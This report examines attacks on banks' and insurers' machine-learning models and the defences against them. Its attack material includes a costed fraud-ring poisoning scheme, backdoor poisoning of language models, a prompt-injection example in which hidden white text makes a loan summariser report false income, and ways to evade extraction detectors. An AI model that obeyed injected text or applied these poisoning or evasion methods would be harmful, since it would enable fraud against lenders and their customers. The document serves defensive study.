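An outsider without access to a model's parameters may still be able to influence the data used to set them. Banks regularly retrain fraud models on past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine, and customers' behaviour largely determines those labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that fraud labels come from cardholders' complaints. Genuine payments mostly get their label after a fixed period, according to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), so in practice a payment that nobody complains about is treated as genuine.

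Suppose a bank sends a code to the cardholder's phone whenever its model estimates the chance of fraud at 5% or more. In the training data, 100 of the 1,000 payments of about £200 to newly opened online shops were fraudulent, so the model estimates a 10% chance of fraud for such payments. The bank sends the code, and a thief who has only the card number can't complete the purchase.

A fraud ring now opens 40 accounts and an online shop. It makes 1,200 payments of this type to its own shop, enters the code each time and never complains. After the waiting period, the bank labels all 1,200 as genuine and retrains the model:

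before: 100 / 1,000 = 10%

after: 100 / (1,000 + 1,200) = 4.5%

The bank stops sending codes for these payments, and the ring starts using stolen cards. In general, if f of n payments were fraudulent and the threshold is c, the ring needs more than f/c − n payments of its own. Here it needs more than 100/0.05 − 1,000 = 1,000.

The ring has spent £240,000, but nearly all of it has come back through the shop. With a card fee of 2%, the attack costs £4,800, which 24 successful thefts of £200 would cover.

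A real fraud model uses many more fields, but a leaf of a decision tree works in much the same way, because its value depends on the mix of labels among the payments that reach it. The ring would have to know roughly which payments the model groups together, which would be easier with a copy of the model. The ring would also have to avoid attention, since 40 new accounts paying one new shop look a lot like money laundering.

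The bank could limit how much any account contributes to the training data. If it counted at most five payments of this type per account, only 200 of the ring's 1,200 payments would remain, and the estimate would be 100/1,200, or 8.3%, assuming no honest customer exceeded the limit. In practice some honest customers would exceed it, and the model would learn less about them.

Without such a limit, the ring keeps its advantage until complaints about the stolen cards arrive and the bank retrains the model again. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a delay of 30 to 180 days before fraud labels arrive.

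Attackers can also corrupt a model gradually. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI security in finance, describes an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues added a few malicious records at each round of retraining. The error rate was 0.73% at round ten and 30% at round fifteen. The data was artificial and two-dimensional, so the timing may differ for a bank's model. But a bank that compares each new version only with the previous one could easily miss the attack in its early rounds.

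### How few records are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to give language models a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained the trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

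The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Extra clean data did not dilute the poison. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned existing models, which is closer to what a bank does when it adapts a language model to its own records. However, further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors.

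Results for tables of customer data vary a great deal, as a study at the German insurer Debeka shows, so 250 false records may not be enough to take over a credit or fraud model. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) attacked boosted trees and neural networks trained on two public insurance data sets.

The first pair of models predicted health insurance claims from 11,123 training records. Adding one false record with a low claim for a particular person halved that person's predicted claim. Predictions also fell for people who shared only the chosen disease, city and job. An insurer that based its premiums on these models would undercharge such customers, and a dishonest broker could earn more commission by selling them cheap policies.

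The attacks mostly failed against the second pair of models, which were used to detect fraudulent car insurance claims. Getting the chosen claim past the model usually took at least 200 identical false records in a training set of 12,335. Routine removal of duplicates would leave only one of them. When the researchers varied the records to avoid this, the attack had little effect on the boosted model. Their most successful attack on the fraud models relied on a make of car that appeared only three times in the training data, so rare values seem to be a weak point. Making the boosted fraud model much more complex also made it easier to attack.

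The attack in *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) was far more successful, but it assumes the attacker has full access to the training data. It calculates one set of shifts to add to a record's fields, applies it to a small share of the training records and gives those records the label the attacker wants. With 1% of records poisoned, XGBoost models trained on census and bank marketing data gave the attacker's chosen answer for 94% to 99% of shifted records. Accuracy on ordinary records barely changed.

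Tajalli and colleagues also report a success rate of 99.87% in making card payments pass as genuine. This figure may mean little, because about 99.8% of the payments in that data set are genuine, and a model with no backdoor would score nearly as well if the test included those genuine payments. The reverse attack, which makes payments look fraudulent, reached 99.93% and is much better evidence of a working backdoor, though it would be more useful to a saboteur than to a thief. The 1% of data poisoned is also a substantial amount here, about five times the number of real frauds in the data.

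Some attackers can change only the labels in the training data. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the example of a loan applicant who corrupts the data to get one loan approved. They calculated how many labels would have to change before some linear model could fit the data and give the answer the attacker wants. Across 15 public data sets, the average was as low as 3%. For a lender with 100,000 past loans, that would be 3,000 false repayment records. A fraud ring would struggle to create that many, but an employee who can edit the loan database might be able to.

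*When AI Meets Wall Street* also reports that Kure and colleagues cut the share of insurance frauds a model caught from 88% to 47% by flipping 5% of labels. The original paper, *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), describes the change as 5% of fraud labels in a set of 1,000,000 records. If that means 5% of all records, the attack required 50,000 false labels, a conspicuous change.

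A bank may not notice even severe damage if it watches only overall accuracy. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which tested a model that identifies vehicles by their sound, sets out the reason:

loss of accuracy ≤ β

Here β is the share of cases that belong to the class under attack. Relabelling 48 recordings of trucks (0.5% of the training set) as cars made the model mistake about 96% of trucks for cars, while its accuracy stayed at 87.6%. A bank therefore has to measure separately the share of frauds it catches, and it can't do that until the labels arrive.

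### Files and documents that contain instructions

An attacker who can replace a model file, as Hadad did on Google's platform, may not need to change the weights, because some file formats can hold instructions as well as numbers. The best known of these formats is pickle, which stores a series of steps for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved. One of those steps can call almost any function on the machine, including one that starts another program. Python carries out the steps as it opens the file, so hidden code runs before anyone queries the model, with the permissions of whoever opened the file.

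Researchers have found such files on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models there that contained harmful code, including one that gave an outsider remote control of the user's machine. Some of the models may have been other researchers' experiments. In 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, found two malicious models packed in a way that got past the site's scanner.

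Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of their layout. A bank that accepts only these formats will have to convert some older models or do without them. It will also still be exposed to altered weights and to scripts that come with a model. Datasets need the same caution, since the break-in at Hugging Face began with a malicious one ("Theft and loss of access through cloud and model suppliers").

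Language models have a similar weakness with ordinary text. A model receives its owner's instructions and the document it is working on as one stretch of text, and it may follow a sentence in the document as if the owner had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Suppose the example lender uses a language model to summarise the bank statements that applicants upload. An applicant adds an instruction to report a monthly income of £6,000, in white type that no human reader would see, and the summary repeats the figure. *When AI Meets Wall Street* warns of worse cases where instructions in a retrieved document lead an agent to leak data or manipulate a transaction. Filters catch some of these attempts, but an attacker can keep rewording the instructions. As with the late-fee refunds, it is safer to rely on ordinary software outside the model, which could take the income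 from payroll records.

### Defences, and what each would have done at Two Sigma

Separation of duties means that one employee proposes a change and another must approve it, with no technical means of bypassing the approval. At Two Sigma, it would have stopped the alleged parameter changes unless a reviewer had approved them. It slows changes down, and a reviewer who gets 40 small changes a week may stop reading them. It would not necessarily have caught a model that looked good only because of misleading test data. Catching such a model requires someone other than the modeller to choose the data.

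A digital signature protects the approved version after the review. The firm's release system calculates the file's hash and signs it with a secret key, and the server loads only files whose signature matches. This would have caught the changes at Two Sigma only if the signature had covered the parameters. Many systems keep settings in a separate database so that staff can adjust them quickly, and signing the file offers little protection if that database is unsigned. The modellers must not hold the signing key. Like a hash alone, a signature gives no protection if the approved file was already bad.

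A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as training data, software libraries and their versions, and any outside model it builds on. When news breaks of a malicious library, a bank with such lists can find the affected models in minutes instead of weeks. But the lists need constant upkeep, and they would have been almost no help at Two Sigma, where the problem was an employee rather than a component.

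If training is reproducible, a second team can rebuild the model from the recorded data, code and settings and compare it with the live version. At Two Sigma, the rebuilt models would have differed from the altered ones, so this check should have detected the changes if someone had run it after release. Rebuilding is easy for a scorecard but expensive for a large neural network, and an exact match may be impossible. Kühlem and colleagues found that their neural networks varied between training runs, and they note that differences in hardware and software can cause this. If the recorded data was poisoned, the rebuilt model will be poisoned too, so the comparison won't reveal the problem.

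Replaying fixed reference inputs is cheaper. Every day the firm sends the live model the same set of cases and compares the answers with those it recorded when it approved the model. Suppose the example lender does this after someone has changed the weight on missed payments from 0.8 to 0.08:

| Reference applicant | Approved answer | Today's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio 0.30, no missed payments | 0.25 | 0.25 |
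| Debt ratio 0.30, five missed payments | 0.95 | 0.33 |

The change shows up only for the second applicant. The set therefore has to include unusual cases, and for a decision tree it needs at least one case for each leaf. It will still miss a backdoor unless one of the cases happens to contain the trigger.

Two Sigma could have run the same past day's market data through every model each day and compared the results with saved forecasts. This would have revealed an altered model the next morning instead of 21 months later. The saved forecasts would have to be stored where modellers could not change them, or the person who altered a model could update them to match. Approved changes would also trigger alarms, so a firm that changes its models often would have many alarms to check against its record of approvals. Comparing the models' forecasts with each other would also have helped, because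 forecasts that had been distinct would suddenly have moved together.

The same method is the main protection against a supplier updating a model without telling the bank. Language models can word an answer differently each time, so the bank has to score the answers to perhaps 200 questions and look for a shift in the total score. This check will miss small changes to the model.

Drift alarms detect changes in live data over time. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* points out that until labels arrive, these alarms can detect only a change in the inputs. At Two Sigma, editing a parameter did not change share prices or company accounts, so an alarm on the inputs would not have gone off. An alarm on the forecasts might have gone off, although staff could have attributed it to the market.

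Drift alarms can even help a poisoner if the firm's software responds to each one by retraining on the latest data. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a system that can also alert staff or restore an earlier version. On all five data streams with a change introduced at a known point, the system made fewer false retrainings before the change than a simpler version did. But its overall results matched or beat the simpler version's on only one of the five. Holding back from retraining can make a model perform worse when the data has really changed.

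Rollback, or restoring an earlier version of a model, limits the damage once a firm knows something is wrong. It requires old versions that nobody can edit and a log of when each change took place. Two Sigma would have needed both, since Wu allegedly altered the models again to cover up the first changes. The last clean versions would have dated from before November 2021. A trading firm might accept forecasts from a model that old for a few days, but a bank that restored a fraud model from 21 months earlier would miss much of the fraud that used newer methods.

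## Limiting and detecting extraction at the API

A customer can copy a model through permitted queries, and signed model files and change approvals don't prevent this. The owner can make copying harder by returning less information in each answer, allowing fewer queries or watching for patterns that suggest copying. These measures also affect honest customers, who use the same API.

### Rounding and bare decisions

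Rounding the probabilities is the simplest change. Rounded to two decimal places, the example scorecard's three answers are 0.12, 0.73 and 0.23. An attacker who solves the same three equations with these values gets β ≈ −1.99, w₁ ≈ 2.99 and w₂ ≈ 0.78, while the true values are −2, 3 and 0.8. For someone with no missed payments, the highest acceptable debt ratio is 0.667 in both the copy and the original.

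Rounding the answers to one decimal place distorts the copy more. They become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the copy's limit rises to 0.72. But the attacker can recover the lost precision, because a rounded answer changes at a known probability. The answer changes from 0.4 to 0.5 when the true probability is 0.45, and a binary search finds that point in about ten queries. Getting three exact equations then takes about 30 queries instead of three.

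Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the confidence scores returned by models with several possible outcomes. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than training a copy on the model's decisions alone. Rounding protected most of their classification trees better, because it made leaves with similar scores indistinguishable. It did not protect trees that predict an amount, since the amount itself identifies the leaf.

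Honest users lose little from rounding if they only need to know roughly how risky an applicant is. Rounding matters more when defaults are rare, because probabilities of 0.006 and 0.014 both round to 0.01, although a lender might want to charge the second borrower much more.

The API can also return only the decision. Atli, Szyller and colleagues, in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, measured what this did to copies of five image classifiers:

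| Categories the target distinguishes | Copy's accuracy with all probabilities | Copy's accuracy with the top category only |
|---|---|---|
| 257 | 72.2% | 57.2% |
| 200 | 70.9% | 42.5% |
| 43 | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| 10 | 88.2% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 53.5% | 53.5% |

Hiding the probabilities helped most when there were many categories, so it may help less with a loan decision, which has only two. Oliynyk and colleagues' survey lists a much larger fall for work by the same group, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Applicants would hardly notice the change, but a broker could no longer tell a narrow refusal from a hopeless case.

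### Deliberately wrong answers

Some defences, called output perturbation, deliberately change the model's answers. Suppose the lender adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the weighted sum on every query. The applicant with a debt ratio of 0.30 and one missed payment has a true sum of −0.3 and should get the loan, but the noise would cause a refusal about 16% of the time. An attacker who sees the probabilities can send the same case 100 times and average the results, which cuts the typical error to 0.03, while the applicant, who applies only once, is exposed to the full error.

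The lender could store each altered answer and reuse it, so that repeating a query reveals nothing new. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) applies this idea to software that predicts costs and then chooses a plan. When a query falls near the border between two plans, the defence may return the neighbouring plan, and it returns the same plan if the query is repeated. At a lender, an applicant refused by mistake because of the noise would be refused again each time they reapplied with the same details. An attacker could also submit 100 slightly different applications and fit a line through the answers to average out the noise.

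An attacker can remove random errors in bare decisions just as easily. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that if a service gives the wrong label less than half the time, the number of queries an attacker needs rises only by a logarithmic factor. If the lender reversed one decision in ten at random, one honest applicant in ten would get the wrong decision, but an attacker could send each query nine times and accept the majority answer, which would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Finding an approval limit would then take about 90 queries instead of ten.

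A more selective defence, by Kariyappa and Qureshi, alters answers near the decision boundary, where queries are most useful for copying, according to *Let Them Steal* (2026). In lending, these answers concern borderline applicants, for whom a small error is most likely to change the outcome. *Let Them Steal* also notes that stronger perturbation harms honest users, which makes these defences hard to deploy where quality matters.

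Atli and colleagues altered answers only for queries that didn't resemble the target's training data. A separate classifier flagged these queries, and the API shuffled the probabilities it returned for them. This reduced the accuracy of a copy of the ten-category model from 88.2% to 2.8%. But the classifier also wrongly flagged 4% of genuine queries to that model, and 37% to 39% of those to the 257-category model. In a model with only two outcomes, shuffling would change our applicant's 0.43 to 0.57 and turn an approval into a refusal. The method also works less well the more the attacker's data resembles the training data, so it would probably miss a fraud ring that used stolen bank records.

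Perturbing a credit score is unfair in ways that perturbing an image label is not. Two applicants with identical files could get different decisions. A lender that refuses someone because of added noise has no truthful reason to put in the refusal letter. Groups with more borderline applicants would also receive more wrong decisions.

*Caliber* (2026) points out that a perturbation's effect on a copy depends on the model's design, so firms using earlier defences had to tune its strength by hand for each model. The paper proposes a calibration that avoids this, but a bank would still have to decide how much error its customers should bear.

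### Query quotas and identity checks

A quota limits the number of queries without changing the model's answers. The table shows how long some published attacks would take if each account could send 100 queries a day.

| Attack | Queries | One account | 25 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example scorecard, probabilities | 3 | First day | First day |
| German Credit tree, blank inputs allowed | 1,150 | 12 days | First day (46 each) |
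| Logistic regression, decisions only | 2,050 | 21 days | First day (82 each) |
| Network with one hidden layer, full output | 3 million | 82 years | 3.3 years |

The quota does not protect the scorecard, but it protects the network very well. How well it protects the tree and the logistic regression depends on how many accounts the attacker has. Even if the lender spread each account's allowance evenly over 24 hours, an attacker with 25 accounts would need about half a day to copy the tree.

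Identity checks matter more than the size of the quota. Suppose an account requires only an email address and costs the attacker 10p, so 25 accounts cost £2.50. Halving the quota would make the attacker spend another £2.50 to keep the same pace, but it would also halve every honest customer's allowance. If each account instead requires a verified identity that costs £40 on the black market, 25 accounts cost £1,000. The lender also has to count queries across all of a customer's keys, or the customer can get round the quota by creating more keys.

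Identity checks turn away some honest people, such as recent immigrants with few local records, and others will give up partway through the form. The checks also don't stop a thief who uses a verified customer's key. Quotas need exceptions, because a price comparison site might request 5,000 quotes a day for real customers.

Another approach is to make each query require more computing from the caller. In *Let Them Steal*, Dziedzic and colleagues proposed that callers solve a puzzle for each query, with the difficulty adjusted to the query. In their tests, this increased attackers' computing effort up to 100-fold and at most doubled that of regular users. This could deter an attack that needs 100,000 queries, but it would not protect a scorecard that can be copied with three, even if the puzzles were hard.

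### Detecting extraction from the queries

*PRADA* (2018) describes an early detector that measures the distances between one caller's queries. Distances between ordinary queries tend to follow a normal distribution, but attack programs often create new queries by shifting earlier ones a set distance.

For each new query, PRADA finds the nearest earlier query from the same caller that got the same answer and records the distance. Once it has more than 100 distances, it applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, which gives a number W between 0 and 1. Lower values mean the distances look less like a normal distribution. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold such as 0.96.

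The researchers tested PRADA on models that read handwritten digits and road signs. On the digits model, it detected two attacks within 140 queries and another after 5,560. It raised false alarms on between 0% and 0.6% of 50-query blocks, depending on the model and threshold. At the 0.6% rate, an honest client who sent 6,000 queries (120 blocks) would trigger about 0.7 false alarms on average.

One setting for road signs also caused many false alarms on series of photographs taken while approaching a sign. A mortgage adviser who tries ten slightly different loan amounts for one customer might produce a similar pattern.

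Attackers can hide from PRADA by adding dummy queries that make the distances between queries look normal. The researchers estimate that this takes at least three to ten extra queries for each useful one. An easier way is to split the queries among accounts so that each account stops before the test begins. For example, twelve accounts could share the 1,150 queries for the German Credit tree with fewer than 100 each.

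A detector published in June 2026 examines traffic to language models in batches, which can combine queries from many accounts. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, first convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare a window of 1,500 new queries with past honest ones, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

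MMD² = average similarity within the past queries + average similarity within the new queries − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

Suppose the average similarity among past queries is 0.40. If the new queries are of the same kind, the average similarity among them, and between them and past queries, will also be about 0.40, so the result is 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.80 = 0. A copier's queries might resemble each other more (0.70) and past queries less (0.35), which gives 0.40 + 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.40. The detector averages the result over 20 batches of past queries and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the level that 95% of comparisons between two honest batches stay below, so the owner can set it without examples of attacks.

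Liu and colleagues tested it on 14 pairings of attack queries with honest ones, covering four extraction methods.

| Attacker's share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

PRADA in its original form did badly on the same text, flagging 51.6% of honest users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers'.

The new detector needs a lot of traffic. With windows of 100 queries, it caught only 1.2% of the windows in which 5% of the queries came from an attacker. In one test, attackers who chose less conspicuous queries cut detection at that 5% share from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of their copied model also fell, from 76% to 67%.

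A more serious weakness is that an attacker's queries can get into the records of supposedly honest traffic. When they made up 5% of those records, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows but almost none of the windows in which 5% of the queries were the attacker's.

The 0.3% false alarm rate may not hold in practice, because the honest queries came from fixed collections, but customers' interests change. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran an MMD test on real chat traffic over many weeks. The test flagged 11.6% of the windows that contained no attacker, against a target of 1%.

 

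A bank's chat service that receives 150,000 queries a day would fill 100 windows of 1,500. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, staff would get a false alarm about every three days, and at 11.6% they would get about 12 a day. From each alarm, they would learn only that something in those 1,500 queries was unusual. Both studies used text, so their results are weak evidence of the false-alarm rates to expect with a credit or fraud model.

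### Campaigns spread over many accounts

Khilar studied what an owner can detect if the attacker's accounts share no payment details, devices or network addresses. The experiments mixed 50 simulated attack accounts into weekly groups of real chat users, making up 14% to 50% of each group. Each attack account sent about as many queries as an ordinary user. Detectors that analyzed accounts one at a time found almost none of the attack accounts.

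Detectors that looked for groups of accounts whose topics were unusual when taken together did much better. In 17 weeks of data that Khilar had held out for a final test, they caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. When the attacker added ordinary questions to every account, one version still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks. Campaigns that escaped every detector gave the copied model at most 42% of the skill that an easily detected campaign gave it.

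These results depend on the attacker having a large share of the accounts. At 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. An attacker with 50 accounts among a bank's 100,000 customers would have 0.05%. The detectors also classified the campaign as normal when the attacker increased activity slowly.

Honest use by a group of accounts can look like copying. When groups of three or ten accounts put a standard set of maths questions to the model, one detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for copying. A bank that regularly tests a rented model with fixed questions could set off the same alarm at its supplier.

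Query monitoring works better alongside other evidence. Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of a campaign's accounts when given 30% of them, which a model's owner might identify from a shared payment card. The test assumed that the owner knew the campaign's size and had ideal alarm thresholds, so a real investigation would probably find fewer.

### How many honest customers a false alarm rate flags

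Suppose a lender has 100,000 API customers, of whom ten are copying its model. A detector checks every customer each week, catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers:

copiers flagged: 0.90 × 10 = 9

honest customers flagged: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the flagged customers are copying the model. If each review takes 15 minutes, the lender needs 250 staff hours a week to find nine copiers. If it blocks everyone flagged, it turns away about 111 honest customers for each copier. A false alarm rate of 0.3% would still flag 300 honest customers.

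False alarms also add up over time. If they struck at random each week, 41% of honest customers would get at least one in a year. In practice, the same unusual customers would probably trigger them repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected but each would be treated worse. It is therefore better for an alarm to prompt a further identity check or a lower quota than to close an account.

The same detector is far more useful when few clients call the API. If a lender has 40 brokers and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them each week, it produces about 21 false alarms a year, and the lender can settle each with a phone call.

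### Theoretical limits

Better detectors will not solve all of these problems. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, considers defences that try to recognise extraction from the queries alone. Ideally, such a defence would stop every attacker while letting honest clients use the model freely. Karchmer proves that no efficient defence can guarantee this for every model that a reasonably small decision tree can represent.

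The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that recovering a hidden string of bits from many equations is very hard when some of the equations are wrong. If the assumption holds, an attacker can disguise queries so that a computationally efficient observer can't distinguish them from honest ones, and still learn from the answers.

The theorem rules out guaranteed detection, but a detector can still catch careless attackers. Attackers also need to control the inputs to disguise their queries, and an applicant lacks that control when a credit bureau supplies half of them. The theorem doesn't cover identity checks, because they use information other than the queries.

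Khilar gives a limit that is easier to put into numbers. If honest groups that behave exactly like a copying campaign appear in a share π of weeks, and the owner accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, then:

detection rate ≤ α / π

If such groups appear in 20% of weeks and the owner accepts false alarms in at most 1% of weeks, no detector can catch the campaign in more than 5% of the weeks it runs.

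Khilar also calculated how much an attacker could collect by imitating ordinary traffic as closely as possible. With 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, the attacker could send about 51 useful queries beyond those ordinary users would send anyway before even a detector watching the right accounts could be expected to notice. That is very few for training a language model, but Tramèr and colleagues needed only 41 queries on average to copy a logistic regression model, so this kind of monitoring gives a scorecard almost no protection.

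Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) examine how well altering the answers limits extraction. Their framework, Model Privacy, compares the average squared error in the answers honest users receive with the squared error in the attacker's copy. The table gives their results for an attacker who fits polynomials, which include weighted sums like the scorecard's.

| Change to the answers | Honest users' error | Copy's error after n queries |
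|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0, once n is large enough |
| Independent random noise | U | About U/n |
| The same shift in every answer | U | About U |

If U is 0.25 and the attacker sends 100 queries, independent noise leaves the copied model with an error of roughly 0.0025, a hundredth of the error honest users have to accept.

A constant shift protects the model only as much as it harms honest users. Suppose the lender adds 0.5 to every weighted sum. The attacker recovers both weights exactly but gets −1.5 for β instead of −2. The applicant with a sum of −0.3 now has 0.2 and is refused. If the lender uses the shifted sums to decide loans, the attacker has an exact copy of the rule in use, which is what a fraudster wants.

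Wang and colleagues found defences that hurt attackers more than honest users. One misleads an attacker into fitting a needlessly complicated curve, but the owner has to know the attacker's fitting method and see all the queries before answering any. A loan API has to answer each application as it arrives, and Wang and colleagues leave open the problem of defending against attacks that send queries one at a time.

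Another of their methods pushes every answer towards the category that is most common among the queries. In tests on a hate speech filter, this caused copies of the filter to put nearly everything in one category. If a lender used this method, an applicant's score would depend on who else the broker had asked about that day.

### Choosing defences for three kinds of API

For a public quote tool, perturbation is a poor choice because an insurer has to honour its prices. The insurer could instead round its quotes until visitors prove who they are. From quotes of £400 and £500, rounded to the nearest £50, a visitor can work out only that the factor between them is somewhere between 1.12 and 1.40, whereas with exact prices they could calculate it as 1.25. Rounding also prevents visitors from comparing insurers precisely until they pass the identity check. After that, a limit of perhaps 20 variations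 a month would be enough for most people choosing a car or an excess. Pattern detection is least useful here, because thousands of strangers send a few queries each.

A partner API has few callers, and the lender knows all of them. The lender can return only decisions, base each broker's quota on its usual business and compare the broker's queries with its past ones. It can also check whether the queries lead to loans. A broker that normally submits one full application for every five eligibility checks, and suddenly submits one for every hundred, should have to explain why. The contract can require that every query concern a real customer and let the lender inspect the broker's records. A lender that suspects copying despite these controls may need a watermark or other evidence to prove it ("Recorded thefts and how an owner can prove copying").

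An internal model has to give the firm's own systems full probabilities, since rounding or noise would make the firm's decisions worse. A fraud model may score two million payments a day, so the payment system can't have a low quota. But the firm can give each program its own identity and set limits to match its job. The payment system gets a high limit but can submit only real payments. An analyst's test account can submit invented payments, up to a few hundred a day. An analyst who needs more for a legitimate test would need a colleague's approval.

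## Recorded thefts and how an owner can prove copying

A lender that suspects a broker of copying its scorecard needs evidence that would convince a court. Plenty of court disputes concern stolen trading code, and most involve departing employees who took something with them. Copying through an API is much harder to find in the public record.

### Goldman Sachs and Sergey Aleynikov

Sergey Aleynikov was a programmer on Goldman Sachs's high-frequency trading system, which places orders in fractions of a second. In 2009 a startup called Teza Technologies hired him to build a similar system from scratch. On his last day at Goldman he encrypted more than 500,000 lines of source code and uploaded them to a server in Germany, according to a commentary by Thomas Field. Willkie's *Another Decision in Goldman Code Theft Case* (2018) adds that code also went into a repository Teza used, in breach of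 his confidentiality agreement.

A federal court convicted Aleynikov in 2010 and sentenced him to eight years in prison. He had served one year when an appeals court overturned the conviction, although there was little doubt that he had copied the code. The court held that source code was not a "good" that someone could steal under one of the two laws used to convict him. According to Justia's summary, *United States v. Aleynikov, No. 11-1126 (2d Cir. 2012)* (2012), it also held that the other law covered only secrets tied to products that a firm sells, or makes to sell, across state or national borders. That law did not apply because Goldman used the system itself and had no plans to sell it.

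A bank's credit model would have fallen into the same gap, since the bank uses the model but doesn't sell it. Congress closed the gap later in 2012 by extending the second law to products and services that a firm only uses. A New York state court eventually convicted Aleynikov on similar charges but gave him no more time in jail.

The same appeals court upheld Samarth Agrawal's conviction in 2013. Agrawal had also offered an employer's trading code to a competitor, but he had printed it. Orrick's *Printing Hard Copies of Stolen Source Code* (2013) attributes his imprisonment and the other defendant's freedom to that difference.

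### Headlands and Richard Ho

Headlands Technologies, a Chicago trading firm, says it spent more than $1 billion developing code that it calls atoms and alphas. Alphas are models that predict prices from live data, and atoms are the smaller functions that make them up (Dolmetsch, 2025, *Quant Firm’s $1 Billion Code Is Focus of Rare Criminal Case*). In January 2025 prosecutors charged Richard Ho, a former Headlands developer, with stealing this code for a trading firm he had allegedly founded in secret while still working at Headlands. They say Ho copied code directly and changed the formatting to disguise it. In a separate lawsuit, Headlands claims it lost tens of millions of dollars a month because the new firm made the same trades first.

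Ho pleaded not guilty. The defence argued that the indictment did not identify the stolen secrets precisely enough, but a judge refused to dismiss the charge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Quant Fails to Get $1 Billion Source-Code Theft Charge Tossed* (2026).

The hearings before the trial show how experts try to prove copying. Lee (2026), in *Extra*, reports that an FBI expert compared files from the two firms and found that the programmers had made identical choices 32 times. Both programs, for example, represented one third as a decimal with 15 threes. The expert concluded that Ho's code was derived from Headlands' code.

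If an independent programmer had a 50% chance of making each choice the same way, the chance of 32 matches would be 1 in 4.3 billion. But that calculation assumes the choices are unrelated, and they may not be. Fifteen digits is about the limit of the number format most programs use, so many programmers would stop there. Ho also wrote code at both firms, and one person's habits can produce the same choices twice. Headlands had selected the files that the expert compared. The judge said the key question was whether the code was unique or also used by some 20 other firms.

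Ho denied using any secret recipe when the case reached a jury in late 2026, according to Law360's *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial*.

### Jane Street and Millennium

An employee can take something valuable without copying a file. In April 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued two former traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, and their new employer, the hedge fund group Millennium Management. Jane Street accused the traders of stealing a strategy for trading Indian options that had reportedly earned $1 billion in 2023, according to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street and Millennium settle dispute over alleged trading strategy theft*.

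The traders replied that the business relied on their experience, not on secret "algorithms or automated signals". BNN Bloomberg's *Jane Street Avoids Disclosing Secrets to Millennium in Dispute* reports that the judge refused to stop them from using the strategy while the case continued. The firms settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms, so the court never decided the question Claims Journal (2024) describes, whether a trading strategy can be a trade secret.

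Jane Street's lawsuit drew the attention of India's market regulator, which barred the firm from the country's securities market the following year, as *Sebi unravels Jane Street’s ‘sinister’ trades* recounts. Other owners may have concluded that it is safer to keep quiet.

Prosecutors charged an engineer, Zhengquan Zhang, with taking code for algorithmic trading models from a financial firm in New York, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Nasdaq sued a rival exchange operator over trading technology in 2017 and settled nine years later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nasdaq Settles Trade Secret, Antitrust Lawsuit Over Trading Tech* (2026). A former analyst at the hedge fund Point72 says the firm is withholding $30 million from him in a dispute over alleged theft of AI code, according to Hedgeweek's *Point72 quant claims $30m withheld amid AI code theft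 dispute*. The Two Sigma charges concern altered models rather than stolen ones.

### Has anyone copied a financial model through its API?

The closest case involves life insurance. Compulife Software sells a system that calculates and compares quotes, and anyone could look up individual quotes on its website. Competitors used an automated program to collect millions of them and set up a rival service. The trial court estimated that they took between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, according to FisherBroyles (2024), which shows how hard it can be to establish how much someone took. Compulife's revenue fell afterwards, and fewer people who tried its service went on to subscribe.

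In 2020 an appeals court agreed that the quote database was a trade secret. According to Proskauer's *Wholesale Scraping of Public Data May Be Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2020), looking up quotes by hand would generally have been lawful, but using software to copy a large part of the database could count as "improper means". The same court upheld a finding of liability in August 2024.

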